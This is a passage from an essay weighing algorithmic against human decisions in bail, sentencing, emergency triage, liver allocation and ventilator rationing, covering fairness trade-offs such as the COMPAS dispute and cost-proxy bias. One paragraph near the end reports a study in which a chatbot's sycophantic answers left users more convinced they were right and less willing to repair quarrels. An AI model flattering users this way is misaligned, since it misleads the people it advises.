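The results by race depended on how the researchers set up the rule. Without any constraint, the program would have increased the share of jailed defendants who were Black or Hispanic from about 89 to 90 percent. When the researchers required it to keep the judges' racial mix, it lost almost none of the gain. Rules that reduced the Black share of the jail population still lowered the crime rate by around 23 percent. So for these data, improving racial balance meant giving up little accuracy. But someone still had to choose the constraint, and hiding race from a program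 doesn't remove the need to choose. Estimates from New York show that a sophisticated bail program can discriminate against Black defendants without ever seeing their race. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes how COMPAS, another risk score, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, although its overall error rate was similar for both groups. It presents the dispute over COMPAS as a disagreement about which kind of error should count as unfair.

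### The people whom judges jailed

The researchers know how defendants behaved only if the judge released them, because a person in jail can't miss a court date. The simulation therefore lacks outcomes for people whom the program would release but the judge jailed. This is called the selective-labels problem, because past judges' decisions determined whose behaviour appears in the data.

The obvious remedy, which is to assume that a jailed defendant would have acted like a released defendant with a similar file, can make the program look better than it is. The judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file. A defendant who tells the court that he won't be coming back, or who turns up with an employer who promises to drive him to the hearing, poses a different risk from someone with identical paperwork. When the judge had a good reason to detain someone that the file doesn't show,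 the assumption understates the risk of the program releasing him.

Kleinberg and colleagues deal with this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. Suppose each judge has 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to appear. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge has prevented three failures. Now suppose that, of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, the ten that the program rates riskiest are jailed instead. If six of those ten were among the 15 who failed to appear, nine failures remain. Using the program would then release as many people as the strict judge did, with three fewer failures.

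In this comparison, the program only adds people to the jail, so the researchers never have to guess what a jailed person would have done. In the New York data, the program chose the additional people to jail better than the strict judges did, which is good evidence that the judges were making avoidable mistakes. But the comparison covers less than the headline figures do, because it leaves out anyone whom even the lenient judges would jail. The 41.9 percent reduction in jailing requires the program to release many people whom judges detained, and the researchers had to estimate how these people would behave. They tested how far their results depended on that estimate, but the only direct check would be to release some of these people.

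Later work on the same city suggests that mistakes aren't spread evenly among judges. Courthouse News reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from a defendant's characteristics. The true share may be much higher, but many judges may not make such errors, and a program that replaced every judge would replace them too.

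### What happened when courts adopted scores

Several American courts have given judges risk scores, but the effects have been far smaller than the simulation would suggest. Kentucky made a score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the share of people released rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly.

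In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether the judge saw an algorithm's score. Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) that seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards.

Judges in all of these courts could override the score, so the results can't show what would happen if the program decided alone, and a critic could blame the judges for wasting a good forecast. Evidence from sentencing in Virginia weakens that criticism. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges there responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.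 One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth is among the strongest predictors of further crime, so a program based only on risk will sentence a nineteen-year-old more harshly than a forty-year-old man with the same record. Many judges do the opposite because they think the nineteen-year-old is less to blame.

A lenient judge may know that a teenager is high-risk and release him anyway, for the teenager's sake. If the teenager then misses his court date, the release can look like a prediction error in a study like Kleinberg's, and the program's record improves by comparison, even though the judge didn't misjudge the risk. Someone making the cost objection can still argue that other people bear the consequences of the judge's leniency, but that is a dispute about values, which an accuracy figure wouldn't settle.

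After the Kleinberg study, New York City adopted a new score that gives defendants up to 25 points based on eight factors. According to *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, its designers projected that it would recommend release without conditions for 86.7 percent of Black defendants, 89.7 percent of Hispanic defendants and 90.7 percent of white defendants. Black defendants would therefore be about 43 percent more likely than white defendants not to get that recommendation (13.3 percent against 9.3 percent). Judges remained free to decide otherwise. While the designers were still working on the score, state legislators required release without bail for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, although they later reversed part of this. In those cases, a general rule changed the outcome without a forecast for each defendant.

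### Language models as judges

A bail algorithm produces a score that someone else must decide how to use, whereas a language model can read both sides' arguments and write a judgment. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes, which 31 American federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, combining a more or less sympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that agreed or conflicted with precedent.

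The defendant's character influenced the human judges, though it had no bearing on the legal question, and precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent closely and ignored sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model into deciding more like the judges and could not. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rule and disregards the rest.

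*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5. This time the case was a lawsuit over a car accident, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 always reached the answer that the researchers considered legally correct, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so about half the time. If litigants are owed the law as written, this result is embarrassing for the judges. It is weaker as a general comparison of accuracy, because it concerns one dispute. Some legal tests also let judges weigh competing considerations, and a judge who did so would count as mistaken here.

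If every court used the same model and it always gave the same answer for the same case, sentences would no longer depend on which judge was assigned, and only the bias term would remain in the equation for bias and noise. Some of the variation would return if counties bought different models or updated them on different dates. A defendant's sentence might then depend on which model or version the county used, which is little better than depending on the judge.

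Following precedent is usually good for defendants, because it lets them know in advance how a court will treat them. It is less good for someone harmed by a bad precedent, who needs a judge willing to distinguish or overturn it. A court of strict formalists would give that person the same answer as everyone before him, and the law would change only when a legislature or a higher court changed it. Some people would welcome that, because they think unelected judges shouldn't change the law.

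Sympathy is harder to assess from these experiments. It was legally irrelevant in the war-crimes appeal, so judges who responded to it were making a mistake, and GPT-4o was right to ignore it. At sentencing, however, the law often requires judges to consider remorse, a brutal childhood or children at home, and a model that ignored such facts would misapply the law. To test this, researchers would have to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the sentence changed by a suitable amount. They would need to agree on how much a brutal childhood should shorten a prison term, but the judges in the 1979 survey disagreed even on how much more prison time a bank robbery deserves than a fraud.

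## Would machine triage save more patients or treat them more fairly?

Triage is the ranking of patients when there is too little care to treat them all at once. Emergency nurses do it when the waiting room is full, and transplant services do it whenever a donor dies. Whoever ranks the patients has to predict how much each would gain from treatment and decide whose gain counts for more. Later events can prove the prediction wrong, but survival statistics cannot settle whose gain should count for more, because that is a moral judgment.

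Suppose three people need the same liver, and a program perfectly predicts how many of the next sixty months each would live with and without it.

| Patient | Months without the liver | Months with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 45 | 42 |
| Ben | 30 | 58 | 28 |
| Cara | 9 | 56 | 47 |

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the British health service considered for sharing out livers. Suppose a program predicts perfectly how long each of three patients would live with and without a transplant. If the goal is to meet the greatest need, the liver goes to Ana, who will die soonest without it. If the goal is to get the most use from the organ, it goes to Ben, who will live longest afterwards. If the goal is the greatest benefit, it goes to Cara, whose life the transplant would extend the most. The predictions are already perfect, so a more accurate program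 wouldn't help anyone choose between the goals.

### How often nurses misjudge urgency

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from I (most urgent) to V. Nurses assign the level using the patient's vital signs and their own judgment. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared these levels with the care that patients went on to receive in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2020. By its definitions, nurses got 32.2 percent of visits wrong, rating 28.9 percent too urgent (overtriage) and 3.3 percent not urgent enough (undertriage).

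Undertriage is much rarer but more dangerous. Sax and colleagues classed about a third of it as meaningful, or 57,794 visits, more than 11,000 a year. Some patients with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs waited at level IV. Among the most critically ill, who needed help such as a breathing tube within an hour of arrival, nurses put only 39 percent in level I, 47 percent in level II and 14 percent lower.

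Undertriage rates differed threefold between hospitals, which is the kind of noise researchers found among judges. Nurses also undertriaged 4.0 percent of Black patients' visits, compared with 3.1 percent of white patients'. After adjustment for age, illness, vital signs and hospital, Black patients still had an 18.5 percent higher risk of undertriage than white patients, and Black men had a 41 percent higher risk than white women.

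These error rates are a harsh measure of the nurses' judgment, because the researchers knew what happened next and the nurses had to predict it. The rates also depend on doctors' decisions, since a correct triage level could look too high if a doctor ordered too few tests for a sick patient. The hospitals used version 4 of the index, and its publisher has since released version 5, which has more guidance on bias. The researchers also did not measure whether wrong levels caused deaths or slower recoveries, so their figures supply the cost formula with a human error rate but not the harm per error.

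Even triage, which looks like pure prediction, includes a moral choice. Someone has to decide how many patients to rush needlessly in order to catch one more stroke in time. The nurses overtriaged almost nine patients for every one they undertriaged. A program with an adjustable threshold could catch more strokes by sending more people with sprains to the front, which would delay other patients.

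### Trials of machine triage

A machine might still predict better. Sax and colleagues cite an electronic system that was more sensitive than the index at identifying patients who needed a hospital bed. But a critic who says that more patients die when triage is reserved for nurses needs evidence that patients do better when a machine takes part.

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (2026), Erkan Boğa, a doctor at a state hospital in Istanbul, randomly assigned 18,000 adults in equal numbers to the Emergency Severity Index, the Manchester Triage System (another widely used scale) or an AI-supported system. Compared with the Manchester group, the AI group had 61 percent lower odds of dying in the emergency department. Complications fell from 10.25 to 4.42 percent, and patients were more satisfied.

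That would be an enormous effect for a change in the order of a queue, and there is reason to doubt it. The trial's 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 0.47. If this is a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, an interval that narrow requires roughly 375 deaths in the Manchester group and 150 in the AI group. About 6 percent of the Manchester patients would then have died before leaving the emergency department, whereas only 1.3 percent of emergency patients in the Californian hospitals even went to intensive care. Perhaps the Turkish department treats far sicker people, but this is one doctor's report from one department, and the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to estimate lives saved.

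The rest of the evidence is thin, and reviews classify it differently. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025) found six studies, which it classes as observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and trials of systems under development. A table in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care* lists another 2025 review, by Yi and colleagues, as covering five randomised trials. The two reviews cover mostly the same countries, and the smallest study in each had 146 patients, so some of the same studies may appear in both under different labels.

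Most large tests of language models for triage have used old records. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) ran several models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. A retrospective test like this can compare a model's ratings with the nurses', but the model has no effect on how long the patients waited. For now, critics have much stronger evidence of human error in emergency triage than of machines correcting it.

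### The formula that ranks liver patients

Formulas already rank some patients for life-saving treatment. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the British organ-donation service, began using an algorithm to choose which adult on the national waiting list is offered a donated liver. Before that, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, then to patients within each centre by estimated need.

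The algorithm computes a Transplant Benefit Score for every eligible patient each time a liver becomes available. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, it uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. One statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list, and another predicts survival after a transplant:

score = predicted days alive over five years with this liver − predicted days alive over five years without it

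The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Children, people whose livers have suddenly failed and people who need several organs are on separate, faster lists. Patients whose conditions the score doesn't suit have their own list, which takes account of waiting time. The computer randomly sends one liver in ten to that list. People chose these exceptions, just as they chose benefit over need as the main goal. Most other countries put the sickest first.

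NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims, more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, simulations had suggested that ranking patients by benefit would achieve both. The results have been more modest. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list before the scheme. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 percent in the best year to 12 percent in the worst. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic and the supply of donors also affected these figures, so comparing them before and after the scheme can't isolate the algorithm's effect.

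### Why younger patients were said to lose

In April 2025, seven patient groups sent the health service a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in fairly young adults.) The groups accepted that fewer people had died waiting, but argued that the score underestimates what younger people gain. They cited a modelling study of patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit, in which older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease on the standard measures but very different scores.

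| Age | Median predicted days without a transplant | Median predicted days with one | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,317 |
| 25 to 49 | 861 | 1,573 | 706 |

The score counts survival over only five years, or 1,826 days, and predicted survival after a transplant covers most of that period for both groups. It leaves out a younger patient's later decades, so the gap between the groups comes almost entirely from how long they are predicted to live without a transplant. If the older patient would live ten years with a new liver and the younger one thirty, counting every year would give gains of about 9 and 28 years, and the younger patient would rank higher instead.

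Part of this complaint is about prediction. Under the score, a younger patient's predicted survival without a transplant is more than three times that of an older patient whose liver is just as diseased, and this prediction may be wrong. Waiting-list records have the same kind of gap as the bail records, because once a patient receives a liver, nobody can observe how long he would have lived without it.

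The rest of the complaint is about ranking. According to PSC Support, the designers used a five-year limit because they had no longer-term data, but the limit works like a moral rule that a sixth year of survival counts for nothing. The score also ignores quality of life, which the charities want it to include. One patient told them of being too ill to work by the second year on the list.

Older patients have a case too. The modelling study reports that death rates on the waiting list evened out across the age groups after 2018. If older people die sooner without a liver, equal waiting times lead to more deaths among them. According to the website agediscrimination.info, younger patients already waited longer before the algorithm, so the scheme did not create the whole gap.

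### Correcting one rule for everyone

A mistake in a formula applies to every patient on the list, so it can reach more people, and faster, than a single surgeon's error. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared as candidates for a liver for eight days, until the service removed it.

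But outsiders could find the age effect by running patients' details through the score and comparing the results. Nobody can test the judgment of the doctors who ranked patients before 2018 in this way. Any bias would have been spread across seven transplant centres and hundreds of private discussions, and nobody could have rerun those discussions with the patient's age changed.

The service can also correct a formula for everyone at once. It re-estimated the score's weights in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero. The patient groups mention another adjustment, meant to fix an unintended effect on people with liver cancer. They still complain that patients can't tell how much each factor counts, and they want independent experts to review the calculation.

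Larger repairs have been slow, and an easily inspected formula did not help any patient who died waiting in the meantime. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's September 2025 response to a draft of the official review, complains that the service had left agreed adjustments unimplemented for more than five years. According to the charity, the draft recommended that age should no longer enter the score as an unadjusted variable, and proposed a right of appeal and a tool for calculating scores. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored the modelling study that the charities cited, so one of the score's critics is now helping to replace it.

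### Who would have got the ventilators

The pandemic brought a similar dispute over ventilators and intensive-care beds. American states and hospitals wrote crisis standards of care, which are rules for rationing scarce treatment. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* explains that all of them abandoned first come, first served and gave priority to the patients most likely to survive. The standards used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, to estimate the chance of survival. SOFA adds up points for failing organs, based on blood pressure, blood oxygen, consciousness and three blood tests. A lower total gave a patient higher priority.

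Researchers had validated SOFA as a predictor of hospital survival in varied patient groups. But a score can predict well on average and still mislead about one group, and nobody knew whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally likely to survive. Two studies soon gave hospitals reason to worry. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* examined 498 intensive-care patients whom clinicians had scored during a surge, in case rationing became necessary. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* studied 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals. Black patients had greater odds of a score of six or more even after adjustment for other factors, though Hispanic patients did not.

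Black patients may have had higher SOFA scores because they arrived sicker. SOFA would then be predicting correctly, and the charge of unfairness would apply to the rule that favours likely survivors, because it penalises people for arriving in poorer health. Or the score may have overstated their risk of dying. Someone with long-standing kidney disease, for example, can score points on one of the blood tests without being close to death. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* gives some support to the second explanation. In the hospital system it studied, Black patients with COVID had higher scores than white patients but did not die in hospital at a significantly different rate. This doesn't prove that the score was wrong, because the study may have missed a real difference in deaths.

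If a score overstates one group's risk, statisticians can recalibrate it, which should save more lives and be fairer. If the score is accurate, giving sicker groups a better chance means accepting some extra deaths, and a legislature or hospital board has to decide whether to do so. Going back to first come, first served wouldn't avoid the choice, since it favours people who live near a hospital or can get there quickly.

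### Where triage helps the critics

Triage provides one of the best examples for the arbitrariness objection. The British algorithm covers only livers from donors whose brains have died, which are about half the supply. When a donor is declared dead because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose who gets it. The same patient may therefore be ranked by software for one liver and by doctors for another, depending on how each donor died. It is hard to see a moral reason to require a human choice only for the second kind of liver, though there may be practical ones.

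Defenders can reply that people still make the moral decision, because a committee chose benefit as the goal and surgeons can refuse an offer. Surgeons do refuse, since one patient had 34 offers in ninety months. But a surgeon who refuses is judging whether the liver suits the patient, not who on the national list deserves it most. A defender who relies on the committee has also accepted the split that critics propose for bail, in which people set the priorities and a machine applies them.

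PSC Support makes a better argument for keeping some human choice. Doctors allocate some livers themselves, and PSC Support calls these a lifeline for some PSC patients because doctors can give them to people whom the score has disadvantaged. It wants this to continue until a new scheme has proved fair. But this argument justifies keeping doctors involved only while the formula is flawed, so it doesn't show that ranking patients should be reserved for humans.

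Triage supports the cost objection less strongly. Nurses make many errors, some of which affect Black patients more, but the evidence that machines would save more of these patients is still weak. The number of lives saved is uncertain even for the liver scheme, the fullest test in actual use.

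## Who decides what counts as a better decision?

The cost objection starts from the premise that a machine makes fewer harmful errors than people "by a fair measure". That measure is usually an outcome researchers can count, such as crashes per million miles or missed court dates. Defenders of reserving moral decisions for humans can reply that somebody had to choose the measure, and that this choice determines whose harm counts and how much. A critic who claims that the program decides better has therefore already made a moral decision, much like the one in dispute. This reply is a stronger challenge than doubts about the technology, because improving the program's accuracy would not resolve it.

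The reply has little force against crash counts, since almost everyone wants fewer crashes. Other outcome metrics can measure the wrong thing, as when a court wants to know who will commit a crime but the program predicts whom the police will arrest. They can also leave out something that matters, such as mercy or the welfare of a prisoner's children. Even a metric that includes everything that matters can depend on how much of one good to give up for another, which people dispute. Better data can often correct a metric that measures the wrong thing, but people could know every fact about a case and still disagree about the trade-off.

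### Predicting bills instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so many systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave every patient a risk score. Those in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th percentile.

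The hospital wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but the software predicted their medical costs, which are usually higher for sicker people. The software didn't use race as an input, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of doctors. As a result, Black patients at the cutoff for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while white patients with the same score had 3.8.

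The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The software performed well by its own measure, which was cost. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with the bills would have approved the software, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not have raised the scores of the sicker Black patients.

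Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the target mattered by training new programs on the same data and changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. A choice that looks technical nearly doubled Black patients' share of the places. Whether predicting cost was simply a mistake is also debatable, since the programme existed partly to save money and a manager who cared only about the budget could have defended the choice.

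Criminal records have a similar problem. Suppose 100 people leave jail in each of two neighbourhoods, and 50 in each commit a new crime. The police catch all 50 in the first neighbourhood but only 20 in the second. A program trained on arrests would rate people from the first neighbourhood two and a half times as dangerous, and next year's arrests would seem to confirm those ratings.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that a prison sentence can change the behaviour that was being predicted, because whether someone reoffends depends partly on what happens to him in prison and whether he can find work afterwards. They conclude that nobody can assess the accuracy of many such predictions. That goes too far for bail, because a court learns whether the defendants it released returned to court, though not whether those it jailed would have.

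### What the metric leaves out

A missing target is harder to notice, because nothing in the results shows that anything is wrong. Suppose a court sentences two women for the same fraud. They have identical records and the same 20 percent chance of reoffending, but one is raising two small children alone. A program designed only to reduce reoffending would give both women the same sentence, even if its predictions were perfect.

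*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) mentions Tammy Dobbs, whose medical assistance an algorithm wrongly cut in half because it ignored one of her health conditions. Adding that missing fact would have helped the algorithm do the job its designers intended. The sentencing program has a different problem. It could have a complete file on the children and still give them no weight, because they don't affect the result it was built to produce.

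Designers could add some missing targets. If a legislature decided that each month a child spends in care should count against a prison term, a program could include that factor. Mercy is harder to add. A program that spares everyone whose file meets certain conditions is applying a lenient rule, and some people would say that mercy means making an exception when no rule requires one. Others would welcome an end to exceptions that depend on whether the judge likes the defendant.

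Solove and Matsumi argue that machines push decisions towards whatever is easy to count. A college could admit students very consistently by using only grades and test scores, but it may also want a mixture of interests and a few applicants with unusual lives. They think machines struggle with this sort of deliberate inconsistency. Their argument applies well to risk scores but less well to language models, which can read a letter about a defendant's children and discuss how it should affect the sentence. A model may still not give the letter the right weight. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy did not sway GPT-4o's decisions, which shows that a model may not adopt a judge's priorities even when asked to.

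They use these gaps to attack what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the claim that machines should take over because people decide so badly. They reply that bad human decisions don't show that a machine's would be good. Whether someone is guilty has a correct answer, but they doubt that any sentence can be called "accurate" while people disagree about what punishment is for. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies only on disagreement among judges, but it is weaker against a critic who names a standard, defends it and then shows that the machine meets it more often than people do.

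Solove and Matsumi also see some good in human inconsistency, because a bias that varies from one decider to the next may do less harm than a bias applied to everyone. This seems right in hiring. An applicant whom a prejudiced manager rejects can apply elsewhere, but that won't help if every employer uses the same biased software. The argument seems weaker for a defendant, who gets one judge and cannot switch to another.

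### Two ways to be fair

Targets for a decision can conflict, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score in *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica objected that COMPAS had a higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants than for white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even when the false alarm rates differ.

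Suppose a court releases 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B reoffend. In both groups, a "high risk" label means a 60 percent chance of reoffending and a "low risk" label means 10 percent. If h is the number of people in group A with the high-risk label, then:

0.6h + 0.1(100 − h) = 50

This gives h = 80. For group B the right-hand side is 20, which gives h = 20.

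| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 48 | 12 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 2 | 8 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 18 | 72 |
| False-positive rate | 32 of 50 = 64% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| False-negative rate | 2 of 50 = 4% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people labeled high-risk among those who would not have reoffended. The label indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups, as Northpointe would want. But people who would not have reoffended have a 64 percent chance of being labeled high-risk in group A and a 10 percent chance in group B, the kind of gap ProPublica complained about.

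No cleverer choice of labels can avoid this. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the label misses. Then:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For group A, this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.96, or 64 percent. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10 percent. If v is the same for both groups but p is different, the groups cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate, unless the label is never wrong when it marks someone as high-risk or it catches no reoffenders. Cox quotes a more general result from 2016 by Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the New York bail study, and his co-authors. They proved that three natural conditions of fairness can all be met only in "highly constrained special cases", and that a similar limit applies to meeting them approximately.

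A court that detains everyone with a high-risk label could still decide to equalise the false-positive rates. To lower group A's rate to about 10 percent, it would have to detain only about 12 of the 80 people labelled high-risk, chosen at random, and about 41 more reoffenders would go free. To raise group B's rate to 64 percent, it would have to detain 48 people labelled low-risk, about 43 of whom would not have reoffended. Few people would choose the second option. The first is a serious choice between protecting harmless people in group A from detention and protecting the future victims of those released, and the data in the table are not enough to decide it.

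The numbers may be wrong. If heavier policing explains part of the gap between 50 and 20, some of the conflict comes from a wrong target, and better crime data would reduce it. Someone would still have to make the choice if any gap remained.

### Fixing the answer in advance

Even one person can be torn over a trade-off. A judge may know every fact about a defendant and still be unsure what to do, because she partly believes that offenders should get what they deserve and partly that punishment should only prevent crime. Cox, who teaches law at Fordham University, calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do.

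She separates normative uncertainty from the problem of telling a machine what one wants. In an example she takes from children's television, children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts the children in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but gave a bad instruction, whereas a designer with normative uncertainty doesn't know what instruction to give.

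According to Cox, people who promise better decisions from machines usually pick the theory they find most plausible and build it in. She tests that approach on an imaginary judge called Chief Justice Robot. In one case, the designers think theory 1 is slightly more likely than theory 2 to be the right account of a judge's duty. Theory 1 permits a ruling for either side, while theory 2 permits only a ruling for the plaintiff. Ruling for the plaintiff would be right on both theories, but a robot that follows only theory 1 might rule for the defendant.

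In her other case, the designers are 90 percent sure of theory 1, which favours the defendant but treats a ruling for the plaintiff as a minor mistake. On theory 2, a ruling for the defendant would be a huge mistake. If a minor mistake costs 1 and a huge one costs 100, the expected costs are:

- ruling for the plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- ruling for the defendant: 0.1 × 100 = 10

The robot follows theory 1 and rules for the defendant. With these probabilities, that is the worse choice whenever the huge mistake is more than nine times as bad as the minor one.

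The calculation assumes that both theories measure mistakes on the same scale. Cox warns that they often don't, and that some theories have no scale at all. For example, someone who believes in desert may refuse to say how many years of undeserved prison are as bad as one preventable assault. Cox has no general solution and says that nobody else has one either.

She would therefore ask how much to decide in advance, rather than whether humans or machines are better. Drivers need fixed rules because they have no time to think. Cox recommends never swerving for a squirrel, although the same rule would be a bad one for a driver facing a kangaroo. Courts are different, because part of their job is to confront hard cases. A judge can wait for the facts, and an unexpected fact may change her view of which theory is right as well as what her theory requires.

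This is a good argument against a program that applies one theory to every defendant, but a weaker one for human judges, because Cox doesn't show that they hedge well between theories. The link between judges' goals and their sentences in the 1979 survey looks a lot like each judge picking a favourite theory and sticking to it. Cox also undercuts the popular defence that only human judges can explain their decisions, because a judge who sensibly hedges between theories will often write an opinion that leaves out some of her actual reasons.

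The argument also does not rule out every kind of machine. Cox describes research on systems that stay uncertain about what people want, act cautiously and ask questions. She accepts that such a system might be suitable even for courts, as long as it keeps consulting people. If so, she objects mainly to building machines that treat a moral question as settled.

### Rating moral advice

Perhaps people could judge the quality of moral decisions directly, without an outcome metric. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025), Americans rated advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

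A rating of "correct" measures correctness only if the raters can recognise a correct answer. Researchers can check raters' judgements of arithmetic against the right answers, but moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to check against. If most people in a slaveholding town had rated advice to return a runaway above advice to hide her, their ratings would have measured what they believed without showing what anyone ought to have done.

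People may also rate advice highly because it is well written or takes their side. Later in 2025, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, reported experiments in which participants rated a chatbot's flattering answers as higher in quality, even though these answers left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. A good adviser sometimes has to tell people that the quarrel is their own fault, and may get a worse rating for it. Cox likewise worries that a flattering chatbot would make judges overconfident.

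The Ethicist comparison is evidence against the view that machine advice is obviously hollow, since readers evidently didn't find it so, but it doesn't show that the model reasons well. Cox cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues on evaluating moral competence in language models, and notes how hard it is to assess text that may only mimic competent reasoning. Easy cases are little help, because good and bad theories often give the same answers to them.

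Researchers can run stricter tests without agreeing on the right answers. They could change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the person asking, and see whether the advice changes. An adviser that failed would be unreliable on almost any moral view. But passing wouldn't prove much, because an adviser could give consistently cruel advice.

### How far the critics can answer

The critics can point out that people also apply a measure, even if it is hidden. If a judge had detained the same 80 people in group A and 20 in group B, her false-positive rates would also have been 64 and 10 percent, and the defendants would have been no better off if she had never calculated them. So a defender cannot claim that leaving a decision to a person avoids the choice of a metric. In the health study, doctors could have corrected the software's target but hardly did. Black patients made up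 19.2 percent of those enrolled, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent.

But this reply doesn't show that the program's measure is the right one or who should choose it. Voters can remove legislators who accept a false-positive rate of 64 percent, but not an engineer who accepted it as a default setting.

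Another reply is that some machines do better on every plausible measure, so nobody has to choose between the measures. The health study comes close to an example. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the 1.3 percent of patients who joined the programme with groups of the same size that two of their own algorithms would have picked.

| Who joins | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
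|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 2.9% | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | 10.0% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 6.7% | 7.6% | 29.2% |

The program that predicted health found patients with higher costs and more illness than those who actually enrolled, and it also found more of the Black patients whom the original software had ranked too low. A hospital would have reason to use that program whichever of these measures it preferred. The program that predicted cost also found patients with higher costs and more illness than those who enrolled, but it found fewer of those Black patients, so choosing it would require a trade-off.

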